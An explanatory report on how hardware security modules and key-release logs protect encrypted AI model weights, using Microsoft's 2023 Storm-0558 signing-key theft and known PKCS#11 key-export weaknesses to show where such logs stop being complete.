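# How keys leave hardware protection, and what that does to the logging of model weight decryption

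## What a hardware security module protects and what a key-release log records

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them. It is designed to keep anyone from reading the keys outside it. Banks and certificate authorities have used HSMs for decades. A newer use is protecting AI model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. A developer can store the weights encrypted, keep the key in an HSM and have a service log each time it releases a key. A security team investigating a break-in, or an outside auditor, can then use the log to work out where the weights have been readable.

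That works only as long as the key has no readable copy elsewhere. Anyone with such a copy can decrypt the weights without asking the service, so the log has no entry for it. Exports, backups and the files that computers write when they crash can all contain copies. In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 were found to have one of Microsoft's signing keys. How much a copy reduces the log's usefulness depends on which key was copied and what the log recorded.

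### Keys and the devices that hold them

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data into data that looks random. Modern keys are random strings, usually of 128 or 256 bits. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who can encrypt with it can also decrypt with it. Symmetric encryption is fast, which weight files need because they are so large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, while a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes.

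That difference in size is a good reason to encrypt the file, because 32 bytes are easier to guard than two terabytes that many machines have to load. It also means that a thief can take the key unnoticed, which they could not do with the weights. The thief also needs the encrypted file, but may have stolen it long before. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow developers to keep the encrypted file under weaker protection than the machines that decrypt it, for example in cloud storage, and warn that an attacker can steal it there and wait until the keys are compromised.

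A signing key is the private half of a key pair. Its holder uses it to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public half can check that the signature came from that private key and that the message hasn't changed since. Signing does not hide the message. Login systems use signatures to confirm users' identities, and software companies use them to show that updates are genuine, so a thief with a copy of the private key can forge logins or updates.

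An HSM suits signing keys well. The message (or a short fingerprint of it) goes in, the signature comes out and the key stays inside. If the device logs its operations, the log lists every signature made with the key, provided again that no copy of the key exists. A key for weight files is harder to keep inside, because the HSM would have to process the whole two terabytes each time a server starts, and HSMs are small computers designed for short inputs.

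Most developers would use a key management service rather than talk to an HSM directly. The service, usually backed by HSMs, checks and logs requests to use keys. The large cloud companies all sell one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that, with such a service, reading the weights depends on being authorized by the service's policy rather than on knowing the key. This is true only while nobody knows the key.

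### One weight file, from encryption to use

Developers usually get around the size problem with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key D encrypts the weights W, and a master key M, which stays in the HSM, encrypts D. Encrypting one key under another so that it can be moved or stored is called wrapping. The developer stores E(D, W) and E(M, D), where E(k, x) is the encryption of x under the key k. Someone without access to either M or D can't decrypt either object.

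The machine where the developer prepares the finished model first asks the key management service for a new data key. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a call for this. According to AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, the call returns two versions of the same key, one readable and one encrypted under a master key that the caller has named. The data key's bytes are random and unrelated to the caller or the master key, so nobody can work out the data key from either. The machine encrypts the weights with the readable version and should then erase it. It stores the encrypted version next to the weights.

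A key release occurs when the key management service hands a usable data key to a requester. This first call is therefore a key release, though it is easy to overlook in the log because it happens before any server has asked to run the model. AWS's *Generate data keys* notes that the readable copy is optional, but a machine that has to encrypt the weights needs it.

The two encrypted objects can now be stored almost anywhere. NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on other people's machines, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes* (latest version June 2026), gives three options for the weights in its chapter *Workload and Model Lifecycle*. The encrypted weights can be included in the software image, be kept on encrypted storage that the server mounts, or be sent over the network after the server has booted.

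To run the model, a server loads E(D, W) and E(M, D). It cannot decrypt either one itself, so it sends E(M, D) to the key management service with a request to unwrap it. The service then checks whether this server may have the key. In a simple set-up, the server presents account credentials, and anyone who steals them can make the same request from another machine.

Stricter designs tie the key to a particular program on particular hardware. They run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory the host's operator should be unable to read, even with full control of the operating system. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the code it runs and certain settings, such as whether debugging features are off. To identify the code, the hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, a short fingerprint that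 changes if the software changes. Engineers call this hash a measurement. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a random number that the verifier picks anew for each request, so that an attacker cannot record a good attestation and reuse it later.

The service checks all this against its policy. A sample policy from AWS lets its TEE product, Nitro Enclaves, use a key only if the measurements in the attestation match those the key's owner listed. In NVIDIA's flow, the verifier also rejects requests that show unexpected firmware, disabled security features or a graphics processor in an unapproved state.

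If the request passes, the service logs it and releases the key. The service can ensure that every release is logged by writing the entry first and refusing the key if the write fails. If it releases the key first, a fault before the write leaves a release with no entry.

The key needs protection during release because the reply crosses an untrusted host machine. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. The service unwraps D with the master key, re-encrypts it under that public key and sends it back through the host software, which cannot decrypt it. Inside the TEE, the program recovers D, decrypts E(D, W) in memory and loads the model.

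Models run mostly on accelerators such as graphics processors, which are separate from the main processor, so the weights often have to be transferred again after they are decrypted. Some accelerators have their own TEE. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the main processor decrypts the weights in its TEE, re-encrypts them for the accelerator's TEE and sends them across. These steps all happen after the key management service has released D, and they do not involve it.

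### What an entry contains

The key-release log is the record of key releases, with requester, time and key. AWS's *Decrypt* shows a sample entry for a request to unwrap something with a master key. It gives a user (Alice), a time to the second and the network address from which the request came. It leaves out the ciphertext that Alice sent and the plaintext that she got back, which is sensible, since a log that contained data keys would itself be a collection of outside copies. (An outside copy is a readable copy of a key anywhere other than the HSM or the environment that received it in a release.)

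Attestation makes the log entries more informative. AWS's *Monitoring attested requests* explains that when an enclave sends the request, the entry also includes information from the attestation document, including an identifier for the enclave and the measurement of its software image. An investigator can then see which program got the key as well as which account requested it. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* goes further and calls for recording the virtual machine's identity, the versions of the image and the policy, the decision, the time, the verifier's identity and, for a refusal, the reason. Refusals are worth keeping because a series of them may be the first sign that someone is trying out stolen credentials.

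AWS calls the logged operation Decrypt, but the service decrypts only the data key, and the weights never pass through it. AWS says the service generates, encrypts and decrypts data keys, but does not store or track them or perform cryptographic operations with them. An entry stamped 20:45 therefore shows that a requester obtained a usable key at 20:45. The server may have crashed a second later without decrypting anything, or it may have decrypted the file that evening and again the following week, since a server that keeps the data key in memory can reuse it without creating another log entry.

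The log records key releases rather than decryptions because decryption happens outside the HSM. The data key leaves the HSM by design, since the device cannot process terabytes of data itself. A developer could have the program in the TEE count decryptions, but that count would be only as trustworthy as the program, and it would miss any decryption done elsewhere with a copied key.

A smaller gap is that the AWS entry omits the ciphertext, so it does not show which wrapped data key the requester sent. If a developer wraps the data keys of ten models under one master key, the entries for all ten may look alike unless each request carries a distinguishing label. NVIDIA wants confidential model names kept out of the log, so the label would have to be a neutral identifier.

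### The guarantee and its conditions

With these limits in view, it is possible to say what a complete log would prove. Every decryption of the weight file traces to a logged release if three things hold:

- (a) the master key has no outside copy;
- (b) each released data key stays in the environment that received it, and that environment erases the key after use;
- (c) the service logs every release.

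Suppose the cipher is sound, so nobody can decrypt E(D, W) without D. Anyone who decrypts the file must then have D in readable form, and there are only two ways to get it. One is to unwrap E(M, D), which requires M. Since M exists only in the HSM, the unwrapping went through the service, which logged it. The other is to use a readable D that the service released earlier, either to a server or to the machine that first encrypted the weights. Since no released key leaves the environment that received it, the decryption happened in that environment, and the log has an entry for it.

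"Traces to" is a deliberately weak relation. Many decryptions can trace to one entry, and an entry can have no decryptions that trace to it. The guarantee rules out decryption in a place that the log does not list.

The guarantee also does not prevent theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, edits the master key's policy to give himself access and decrypts them. All three conditions can still hold until the key reaches him. Because he used the service, the log has an entry under his name or a stolen one. He may then try to disable or alter the log, which is a good reason to keep it where the key administrator cannot do either.

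The guarantee also covers only decryptions, and weights can be stolen without one. Training normally leaves the weights unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that unless the developer destroys this original after encrypting it, a thief can take it without needing the keys. A thief could also take a careless backup of the weights, or copy the server's memory once the model is running. Even a perfect key-release log would not record any of these thefts.

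Logging every release is ordinary engineering, and a developer can test it by requesting keys and looking for the entries. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* prescribes a similar test, in which an approved program attests, receives a harmless sample key and leaves an audit record that the tester retains. The requirements about copies are harder to check, because a developer has to establish that a copy does not exist. An HSM's log can accurately record everything the HSM did and still not show that somebody restored the master key from a backup on another machine. The same appendix also includes a test in which testers attempt a memory dump, which should fail. That result shows that one route for copying a data key is closed on the configuration they tested.

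A copied data key decrypts only the files encrypted under it, while a copied master key decrypts every data key wrapped with it, and the wrapped keys are usually stored beside the weights. Data keys can leak from many more places, however, because every server that loads the model receives them in normal operation, whereas the master key should never leave the HSM. Servers should therefore erase data keys after use, since any later copy of a server's memory will include the keys still in it.

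### Published designs, and what developers have said about their own

Government advice on this is brief. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, tells organizations to encrypt weights at rest and store the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". That phrase leaves open whether the HSM should decrypt the data itself or release a key. For archived copies of a model, the agencies recommend keeping the keys in a vault or HSM so that an intruder does not find them alongside the encrypted data. They also recommend storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs, and deleting keys without remnants once a process has finished with them. These last two recommendations correspond fairly closely to complete logging and the erasure of data keys.

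NSA (2024) addressed this guidance to owners of national security systems and to defence contractors that deploy AI systems from an outside developer, not to the companies that train the largest models. The guidance is evidence that several governments regard encrypting weights and keeping the keys in an HSM as good practice, but it doesn't show what any AI laboratory does.

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is far more specific. It recommends logging each use of the key management service to decrypt weights, in order to track down illicit uses. For especially risky models it suggests keeping the service offline except when a server has to load the weights, which would make an unexpected release both harder to obtain and easier to notice. It also compares three places to put the service:

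| Where the key management service runs | What the developer gains | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | Convenience, and often built-in checks of attestations | A stolen administrator account can edit the policy; the cloud company could bypass it |
| A machine that the developer owns | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The developer must build the service securely, check attestations correctly and protect the network link |
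| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Some TEEs have no lasting storage in which to keep a key |

The choice affects the log as well as the key. If the cloud company runs the service and could bypass its policies, a developer who relies on the log also relies on the company to record what its own staff do. Keeping the key inside the TEE has the strongest backing for dangerous models. A 2024 report on securing model weights by the research institute RAND defined five security levels, the top two of which are meant to withstand state-backed attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read those two levels as effectively requiring the key to be kept inside the TEE. But a TEE without lasting storage loses the key when it shuts down. One solution is to keep the TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, though an engineer responsible for such a system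 would have a strong reason to want a backup.

NVIDIA's architecture is designed for a different situation, in which a customer runs someone else's model on the customer's own machines. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says that the model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights while the customer keeps control of the data. The data key is sent to the customer's machines, and whether it stays in the environment that received it depends almost entirely on the TEE. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* therefore places every component that can access readable weights inside the attestation boundary. Customers can restart a failed system in an emergency, but NVIDIA's rules don't give them access to readable keys when they do. If the restart changes a measured component, key release stops until someone has reviewed and approved the new measurement.

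Parts of this architecture are still new. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists two ways to build it, and the one based on Red Hat's software supports confidential graphics processors only as a technology preview. NVIDIA advertises the underlying hardware features for several generations of its chips, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that companies can move any model into a protected enclave without changing code. These vendor descriptions do not show which developers have put their most valuable weights behind such a system, or whether those developers keep the logs.

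Anthropic wrote in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the joint paper in June 2025, that it was working on a system of this design and was "still early in this work". In its plan, only a small loader program on a separate virtual machine can read decrypted data, and a server releases keys only after checking the loader's attestation. Anthropic said at the time that methods for sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not yet well established. It would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. In such a system, attestation can show that the right loader received the data key, but preventing the key from being copied out of the loader's memory depends partly on the compute provider.

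## The Microsoft signing key used by Storm-0558 in 2023

In May and June 2023, intruders used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge logins and read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft has never established how they got the key. A signing key can't decrypt anything, and no model weights were involved, but the case shows in unusual detail what happens when a large technology company finds that someone else has a copy of a key it thought was secure.

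Most of what is publicly known comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, spoke to 20 organizations, including Microsoft, several victims and rival cloud companies. It had to rely largely on Microsoft's own account of events inside the company.

### A key that outlived its retirement date

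Microsoft runs two login systems, each with its own signing keys. The older one, designed more than 20 years ago, serves consumer accounts such as Hotmail. The newer one, now called Entra ID, serves companies and governments. When a user logs in, the system issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is, and services such as email open the account to whoever presents that token. A thief with a signing key can therefore forge a token for any account the key covers, without a password.

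Microsoft created the key in 2016. *Secure Identities*, Microsoft's white paper on its later reforms, describes how keys were created at the time. An engineer at a secure workstation used software to generate a key pair, then copied the private key into encrypted storage. Microsoft concedes in the paper that any manual process leaves room for error, and that an engineer could delete, copy or save a key incorrectly.

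Companies limit the damage from stolen keys by rotating them, which means replacing them at intervals so that old ones stop working. Microsoft had automated this for its enterprise keys and intended to do the same for its consumer keys, but in the meantime engineers rotated those by hand, and infrequently. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but postponed this because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. That same year, it stopped rotating consumer keys entirely after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. By 2023 Microsoft no longer intended the 2016 key to sign anything new, but nobody had removed it, so Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with it.

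Storm-0558 was also inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company, in April 2020, and believes the intruders had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The intruders captured a login token and replayed it to pass as the engineer. Between April and August 2021, they read documents on Microsoft's internal SharePoint sites. Microsoft judged that they were looking for material on its identity systems and on how it manages Azure, its cloud platform.

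Microsoft thinks that this intrusion probably led to the one in 2023. It gave the Board no specific evidence for the link, and its only reason was that it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network. That reason is fairly weak, since Microsoft failed to notice the compromised laptop before connecting it and could have missed other intrusions. The group's history makes it plausible that the attackers went looking for keys. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group that broke into Google in 2009 and in 2011 stole the security company RSA's secret keys for generating login codes. In the 2009 campaign, the attackers tried to find out where companies keep the keys for their login cookies.

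Storm-0558 used the forged tokens to enter the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft dates the start of the intrusion to 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for 30 days. Microsoft first heard of the intrusion on 16 June, so 30 days of logs would reach back only to about the date of the first known activity.

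### Why a consumer key opened enterprise mail

A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes, but because of a separate mistake, this one also gave access to the State Department's. Microsoft described the mistake in a blog post of 6 September 2023, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*.

A service that receives a token has to check that the signature matches one of Microsoft's published public keys and that the key belongs to the login system responsible for the account. A consumer key can produce a valid signature on a token for a government mailbox, and only the second check will catch the problem.

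In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of its consumer and enterprise systems at a single address, because customers wanted applications that could handle both kinds of account. It updated its documentation to tell developers which keys to accept for which accounts. It also supplied code libraries that verified signatures, but it didn't update them to check which system's key had been used. In 2022 the developers of Microsoft's mail system switched to the shared list. They assumed that the library did all the checking, so they didn't add the missing check. From then on the mail system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for enterprise mail.

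If the thieves took the key in 2021, as Microsoft supposes, it could not yet open enterprise mailboxes in this way. A year later, developers who did not know about the theft made a change that allowed this, and the key became far more valuable. An owner who estimates the damage from a lost key by what it could do on the day of the loss may therefore badly underestimate it. The same applies to a master key, because a developer may keep using it to wrap the data keys of new models after someone has copied it.

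Microsoft told the Board that it doesn't know when Storm-0558 discovered the flaw, and speculated that the group found it by trial and error. The key may have given access to more than email, because other applications that relied on Microsoft logins, some of them built by other companies, also trusted tokens signed with it, either by design or because their developers had made a similar mistake. Wiz, a cloud security company that did its own limited review, concluded that the key could sign tokens for many more types of application than Microsoft had first reported. Microsoft said it was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group, that the intruders had entered only Exchange Online, its hosted email service. It thinks they held back to avoid detection.

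### How the misuse came to light

Microsoft found the forged tokens only after the State Department reported odd activity in its mail systems. The department noticed the activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day its security staff received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The staff had worked out which applications normally accessed the department's mailboxes, and the rule checked for departures from that pattern in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to Exchange Online mailboxes. The rule had given false alarms before, and the staff rated these alerts as moderate, but they investigated and called Microsoft the same day, Friday 16 June.

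This took some luck as well as skill, because Microsoft sold the log only as part of a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department had not bought it, and learned of its intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft at first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but later logs showed that the access had begun on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the fuller logging for Commerce, but could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. British investigators had the same problem and could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. CISA afterwards re-created most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed, so the evidence was available to any customer with the premium licence and the staff to read the log.

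For ten days Microsoft assumed that the intruders had used something ordinary, such as stolen passwords or compromised devices. On its early advice, the British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices, because they suspected that somebody was stealing tokens from iPhones. Then, on 26 June, Microsoft realized that its identity system had not issued the tokens at all, and that they carried the signature of the 2016 key. (The Board's dates don't quite fit together. It also has Microsoft invalidating the stolen key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

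The key's age helped the investigators. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed with it, so every new signature by that key had to be a forgery. Microsoft could search its logs for the signature and treat each result as an intrusion. Storm-0558 also kept trying to use the key after Microsoft had invalidated it, and these failed attempts helped to show how far its access had reached. If the group had stolen a key in daily use, its tokens would have been mixed with many genuine ones, and Microsoft would have needed a record of every token it had issued to separate them. The Board notes that Google keeps such a record for as many of its credentials as it can.

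None of this evidence came from where Microsoft kept the key. Storm-0558 signed the tokens with its own malware, so no log on the signing system could record the signing. Microsoft could detect the forgeries only because the intruders had to present each token to a Microsoft service to use it, whereas a thief who decrypts weights with a copied data key never has to show the result to anyone.

### Three accounts of how the key got out

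Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses for how the key was stolen. One was that an insider had taken it while creating it, and some were far-fetched, such as a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. Microsoft assigned a team to each hypothesis and asked it to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

In its blog post of 6 September 2023, Microsoft said its technical investigation had concluded and gave this account. In April 2021 the consumer signing system crashed and wrote a crash dump, a file with the contents of the process's memory. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first, allowed the key to remain. Microsoft's systems did not detect it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network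 to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where a scan for credentials also missed the key. Some time later, Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer with access to that environment. Microsoft had not kept logs from that far back, so it had no record of the intruders copying the file, but it called this "the most probable mechanism" by which they had obtained the key.

Microsoft hedged only the last step. It presented the crash, the dump containing the key and the move to the debugging environment as findings of its investigation, so a reader would naturally have taken them as established. On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction at the top of the same page. The Board dated its report eight days later, and the US government published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

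| | Microsoft, September 2023 | Microsoft, March 2024 | Cyber Safety Review Board, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a crash dump contain the key? | Yes, one from April 2021 | Microsoft has not found one | There is no evidence that one did |
| What did the race condition affect? | Whether the key stayed in the dump | Whether the dump could leave the signing environment | Repeats Microsoft's correction |
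| Did staff move the dump to a debugging environment? | Yes, in line with standard process | They could have, since no rule prohibited it then | There is no evidence that anyone moved the key improperly |
| How did Storm-0558 get the key? | Most probably from the dump, through an engineer's account | Leading hypothesis: operational errors let the key out, and the group reached it in a debugging environment | Unknown |

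In September, Microsoft said the key had survived software designed to remove it because of the race condition. If the race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the signing environment, as the correction indicates, Microsoft no longer has a public explanation of how the key would have stayed in a dump. Microsoft had reported this series of events as fact, but it told the Board only that a dump could have included key material and that someone could have moved such a dump out. It also withdrew some of its assurance about the repairs. In September it wrote that it had corrected the failure of its credential scanning, but in March it wrote that it had found further limitations in such scanning and would deal with them as it discovered them.

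The Board also says Microsoft had only theorized that the crash-dump scenario was technically feasible "in the 2016 timeframe". The blog post had dated the crash to April 2021, and the Board doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Microsoft and the Board also seem to disagree about how likely the crash-dump theory is. In the March update, Microsoft wrote that its leading hypothesis "remains" that operational errors let key material out of the signing environment, and that the intruders then reached it in a debugging environment through a compromised engineer's account. The Board reported that Microsoft had come to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than other theories. These statements can both be true if "operational errors" covers more than dumps. An engineer might have copied the key into a debugging environment by hand, or a backup might have ended up there. Microsoft's wording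 of the hypothesis does not mention a dump. But it still places the intruders' access to the key in the debugging environment, and the dump was the only reason Microsoft had ever published for suspecting that environment. The hypothesis is best read as a guess by people who know the systems well.

Microsoft has not confirmed any of its other 45 hypotheses about how the key was stolen either. It told the Board that it had found no sign of a break-in to the signing system and no evidence of a malicious insider, and that it considered an insider unlikely. Nine months after the discovery, it said it was still searching its network for other copies of the key. It is also unknown whether Storm-0558 took other keys. The theft could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and the first forged tokens in 2023. A developer who lost a master key this way would not know when the key-release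 log had stopped being complete.

Microsoft was slow to admit how little it knew. In November 2023 it told the Board that it had realized soon after publishing the September post that parts of it were wrong, but it took another four months to correct the post, and did so only after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Early in the review, Microsoft had described the errors as "not material". The Board disagreed, and was surely right. A company that knows how it lost a key can close that route and check that it stays closed. For six months Microsoft's customers believed it had done this, when Microsoft didn't know which route to close.

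### Whether the key was ever in an HSM

Neither Microsoft nor the Board says in its published accounts whether the 2016 key was ever in an HSM. If it was, the case would show how a key can get out of one. The only evidence is indirect, and it suggests that the key was never in an HSM.

The best clue that the key existed outside an HSM is the procedure Microsoft describes for 2016. An engineer who can copy a private key into encrypted storage has access to it outside any HSM, even if only briefly. In the same white paper, Microsoft writes that it "now" aims to have all signing keys in HSMs, whereas its current systems, it says, prevent access to the stored keys by other means. The crash-dump story also suggests that the key was outside an HSM. Whether or not it happened, Microsoft's investigators evidently thought that the key could be in the memory of the signing process, where it would not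 have been needed if an HSM had been making the signatures. The Board found that Microsoft had protected its consumer key material insufficiently, and named HSMs among the remedies.

This isn't proof. The "encrypted storage" may have relied on an HSM to hold its encryption key, and an aim to have all keys in HSMs is compatible with some already being there. Still, the case shouldn't be used as an example of an HSM failing. It also doesn't show that an HSM would have prevented the theft, which would depend on whether the device allowed keys to be exported and where the signing took place.

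### What Microsoft changed afterwards

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft revoked the key and cleared cached data that depended on it. It blocked the kind of request Storm-0558 had used and corrected the libraries so they checked whose key had signed a token. It also replaced its other consumer and enterprise signing keys with new ones generated on the enterprise infrastructure, which it considered safer. Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens had stopped working.

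The deeper changes took longer. In November 2023 Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, and the following month it released the white paper on identity. In the post introducing the paper, *Strengthening identity protection in the face of highly sophisticated attacks*, Weinert (2023) wrote that Microsoft had yet to move its consumer keys to the automated system that already managed its enterprise keys. The paper set out a plan to take people out of key handling, store the keys in HSMs, protect them in memory while in use, replace them at least every four weeks and watch for suspicious signatures. Microsoft also planned to isolate the key-management systems so that nobody could back them up and they would not write automatic crash dumps. Closing several routes at once makes sense because Microsoft doesn't know which one the thieves used.

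Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) says that the company had finished moving the consumer and Entra ID token-signing keys in its public and US government clouds to HSM-based storage with automatic rotation, and that it had created all the current keys inside the new system. This matters because a key imported into an HSM may have left copies in its old location. Microsoft had also begun adding proprietary data to its tokens so that forgeries without it could be detected, but few services checked for it at that point.

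The same report gives a two-year retention period for identity-system security logs, which Microsoft says covers the whole life of the current signing keys, now a few weeks. Two years of logs would not have covered the life of the 2016 key, which was seven years old when the theft was discovered.

In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the consumer signing service now ran on confidential virtual machines, whose memory a TEE protects from the host, and that the Entra ID service was moving to them. According to Microsoft, by November 2025 about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID had moved, and its standard libraries were validating more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used within the company.

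The HSM seems to release each key to a confidential virtual machine, which then does the signing, although Microsoft does not spell this out. Microsoft describes the combination of HSMs and confidential virtual machines as protecting keys both in storage and in use. If the HSMs made every signature themselves, the signing service would never hold the keys and would not need to protect them in its memory. The Board had accepted that traditional HSMs may not be workable at some levels of scale. If keys are released this way, Microsoft's signing keys now follow much the same path as a data key for model weights, and their secrecy depends on the TEE as well as on the HSM.

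As far as the public record shows, Microsoft has published nothing since March 2024 that settles how the key got out. In April 2025 it still wrote of attack vectors that it "suspects" the group used. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a post summarizing its July 2026 progress report, covers phishing-resistant logins, AI tools that look for vulnerabilities and preparations for quantum computers, but does not mention the signing keys or the theft. BTW Media's undated review of the case, *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*, also describes how the group obtained the key as unresolved.

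## Keys that are allowed to be exported

Microsoft's 2016 key had probably never been in an HSM. A key that is in one can still leave it, because many HSMs have an export function and the owner chooses which keys it applies to. These exportable keys can leave the HSM either unencrypted or wrapped (encrypted under another key).

Owners have good reasons to export keys. A company that adds a second HSM to share the load needs the same keys in both. A company that changes vendor has to move its keys from the old device to the new one. Some devices also have limited storage. Biehl and Künnemann (2024), in *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, describe how owners of one current model, the YubiHSM 2, wrap keys and store them outside the device for this reason.

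Allowing export is dangerous because a thief can do far more with a copy of a key than with access to the device. *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* (Focardi and Luccio, 2021) gives the example of a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites. An intruder who gets into its HSM can sign false certificates for as long as the access lasts, and the authority can later revoke them. If the intruder leaves with the signing key, the authority has to revoke every certificate it ever signed with that key. A copy of a master key that protects model weights is also more useful to an intruder than access, because an intruder with only access has to go through the HSM each time they use the key, and the owner can log those requests.

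### How PKCS#11 controls export

The most common standard for operating an HSM is PKCS#11, a set of commands that lets the same software work with devices from different makers. The security company RSA proposed it in 1995, and the standards body OASIS took it over in 2012. An application that uses PKCS#11 gives the HSM a reference to a key and never handles the key itself.

PKCS#11 has two kinds of user. Normal users, which are mostly applications, work with the keys. The security officer sets up the device and the other users' access, but can't encrypt or sign anything. Each key has a list of attributes, most of them simple on/off settings, and six of these matter most for export:

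| Attribute | Meaning when it is on | Limits on changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | The HSM will not output the key in readable form | Nobody can switch it off |
| Extractable | The HSM may output the key wrapped under another key | Once it is off, nobody can switch it on again |
| Wrap | The key may encrypt other keys for export | Varies by device |
| Decrypt | The key may decrypt data, and the HSM outputs the result | Varies by device |
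| Trusted | The security officer has approved the key for wrapping others | Only the security officer can switch it on |
| Wrap-with-trusted | The key may leave only under a trusted key | Nobody can switch it off |

A key marked "sensitive" cannot leave the HSM in readable form. If it is also extractable, it can leave wrapped, and from then on its secrecy depends on the wrapping key. An owner could easily assume that "sensitive" means the key stays in the HSM.

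Suppose an HSM exports a master key M wrapped under a key K, and the result, E(K, M), is stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and K can recover M. K may itself have been exported under a third key, J, in which case anyone with J and both wrapped keys can recover K and then M. An unencrypted copy of any key in the chain, taken from any device that has held it, is therefore enough to expose M. A wrapping key may also be short enough to guess. In *On the Security of PKCS #11*, the first published attack on the standard, Clulow (2003) noted that the standard let users wrap a long key under a much shorter one, which a thief could find by trying every possible value.

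The simplest way to protect a master key is to create it with extractable switched off. The owner then can't export it through PKCS#11, even wrapped, and has to rely on whatever method the manufacturer provides for copying keys between its own devices.

An auditor who reads these settings also needs to know what enforces them. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) points out that the "device" behind the interface may be an ordinary program running on a server. A key in such a program can be marked sensitive and unextractable even though it is held in the memory of a normal computer.

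### The conflict between wrapping and decrypting

Clulow, then at the University of Natal in South Africa, found that a single key badly configured to have both the wrap and the decrypt permission could undo the protection of others. An HSM handles a wrapped key like any other encrypted data, so a user can wrap a key and then have the HSM decrypt the result, which outputs the key in readable form. This exposes every exportable key that the user can reach, including those marked sensitive. The user doesn't need to break a cipher or tamper with the hardware, because the HSM permits both requests.

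Letting one key both wrap other keys and decrypt data breaks key separation, the cryptographic rule that each key should have only one purpose. The fix is to ensure that a key that wraps other keys can never decrypt data. PKCS#11 instead let users set the two permissions independently.

A maker can refuse to let a key have permission both to wrap and to decrypt, but Clulow thought that this would solve only part of the problem. A wrapped key carries no record of its permissions, so whoever imports it chooses them. One copy of a key can then have permission to wrap while another has permission to decrypt. Focardi and Luccio add that the two copies may be on different HSMs, in which case neither device can detect the conflict. Clulow concluded that a wrapped key should carry its permissions in a form that nobody could alter, which meant changing the standard.

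The standard's designers claimed that the attacks they discussed could not compromise a sensitive key, since it would always remain sensitive. Clulow thought the conflict did not contradict this claim, because it affects only keys that their owners have made exportable. Focardi and Luccio later disagreed, because a sensitive key comes out in the clear. Their reading seems better, because the designers defined "sensitive" and "unextractable" as separate protections, and "sensitive" was supposed to keep a key from being revealed in the clear. An owner who had read the definition would have had no reason to think that making a sensitive key extractable was unsafe.

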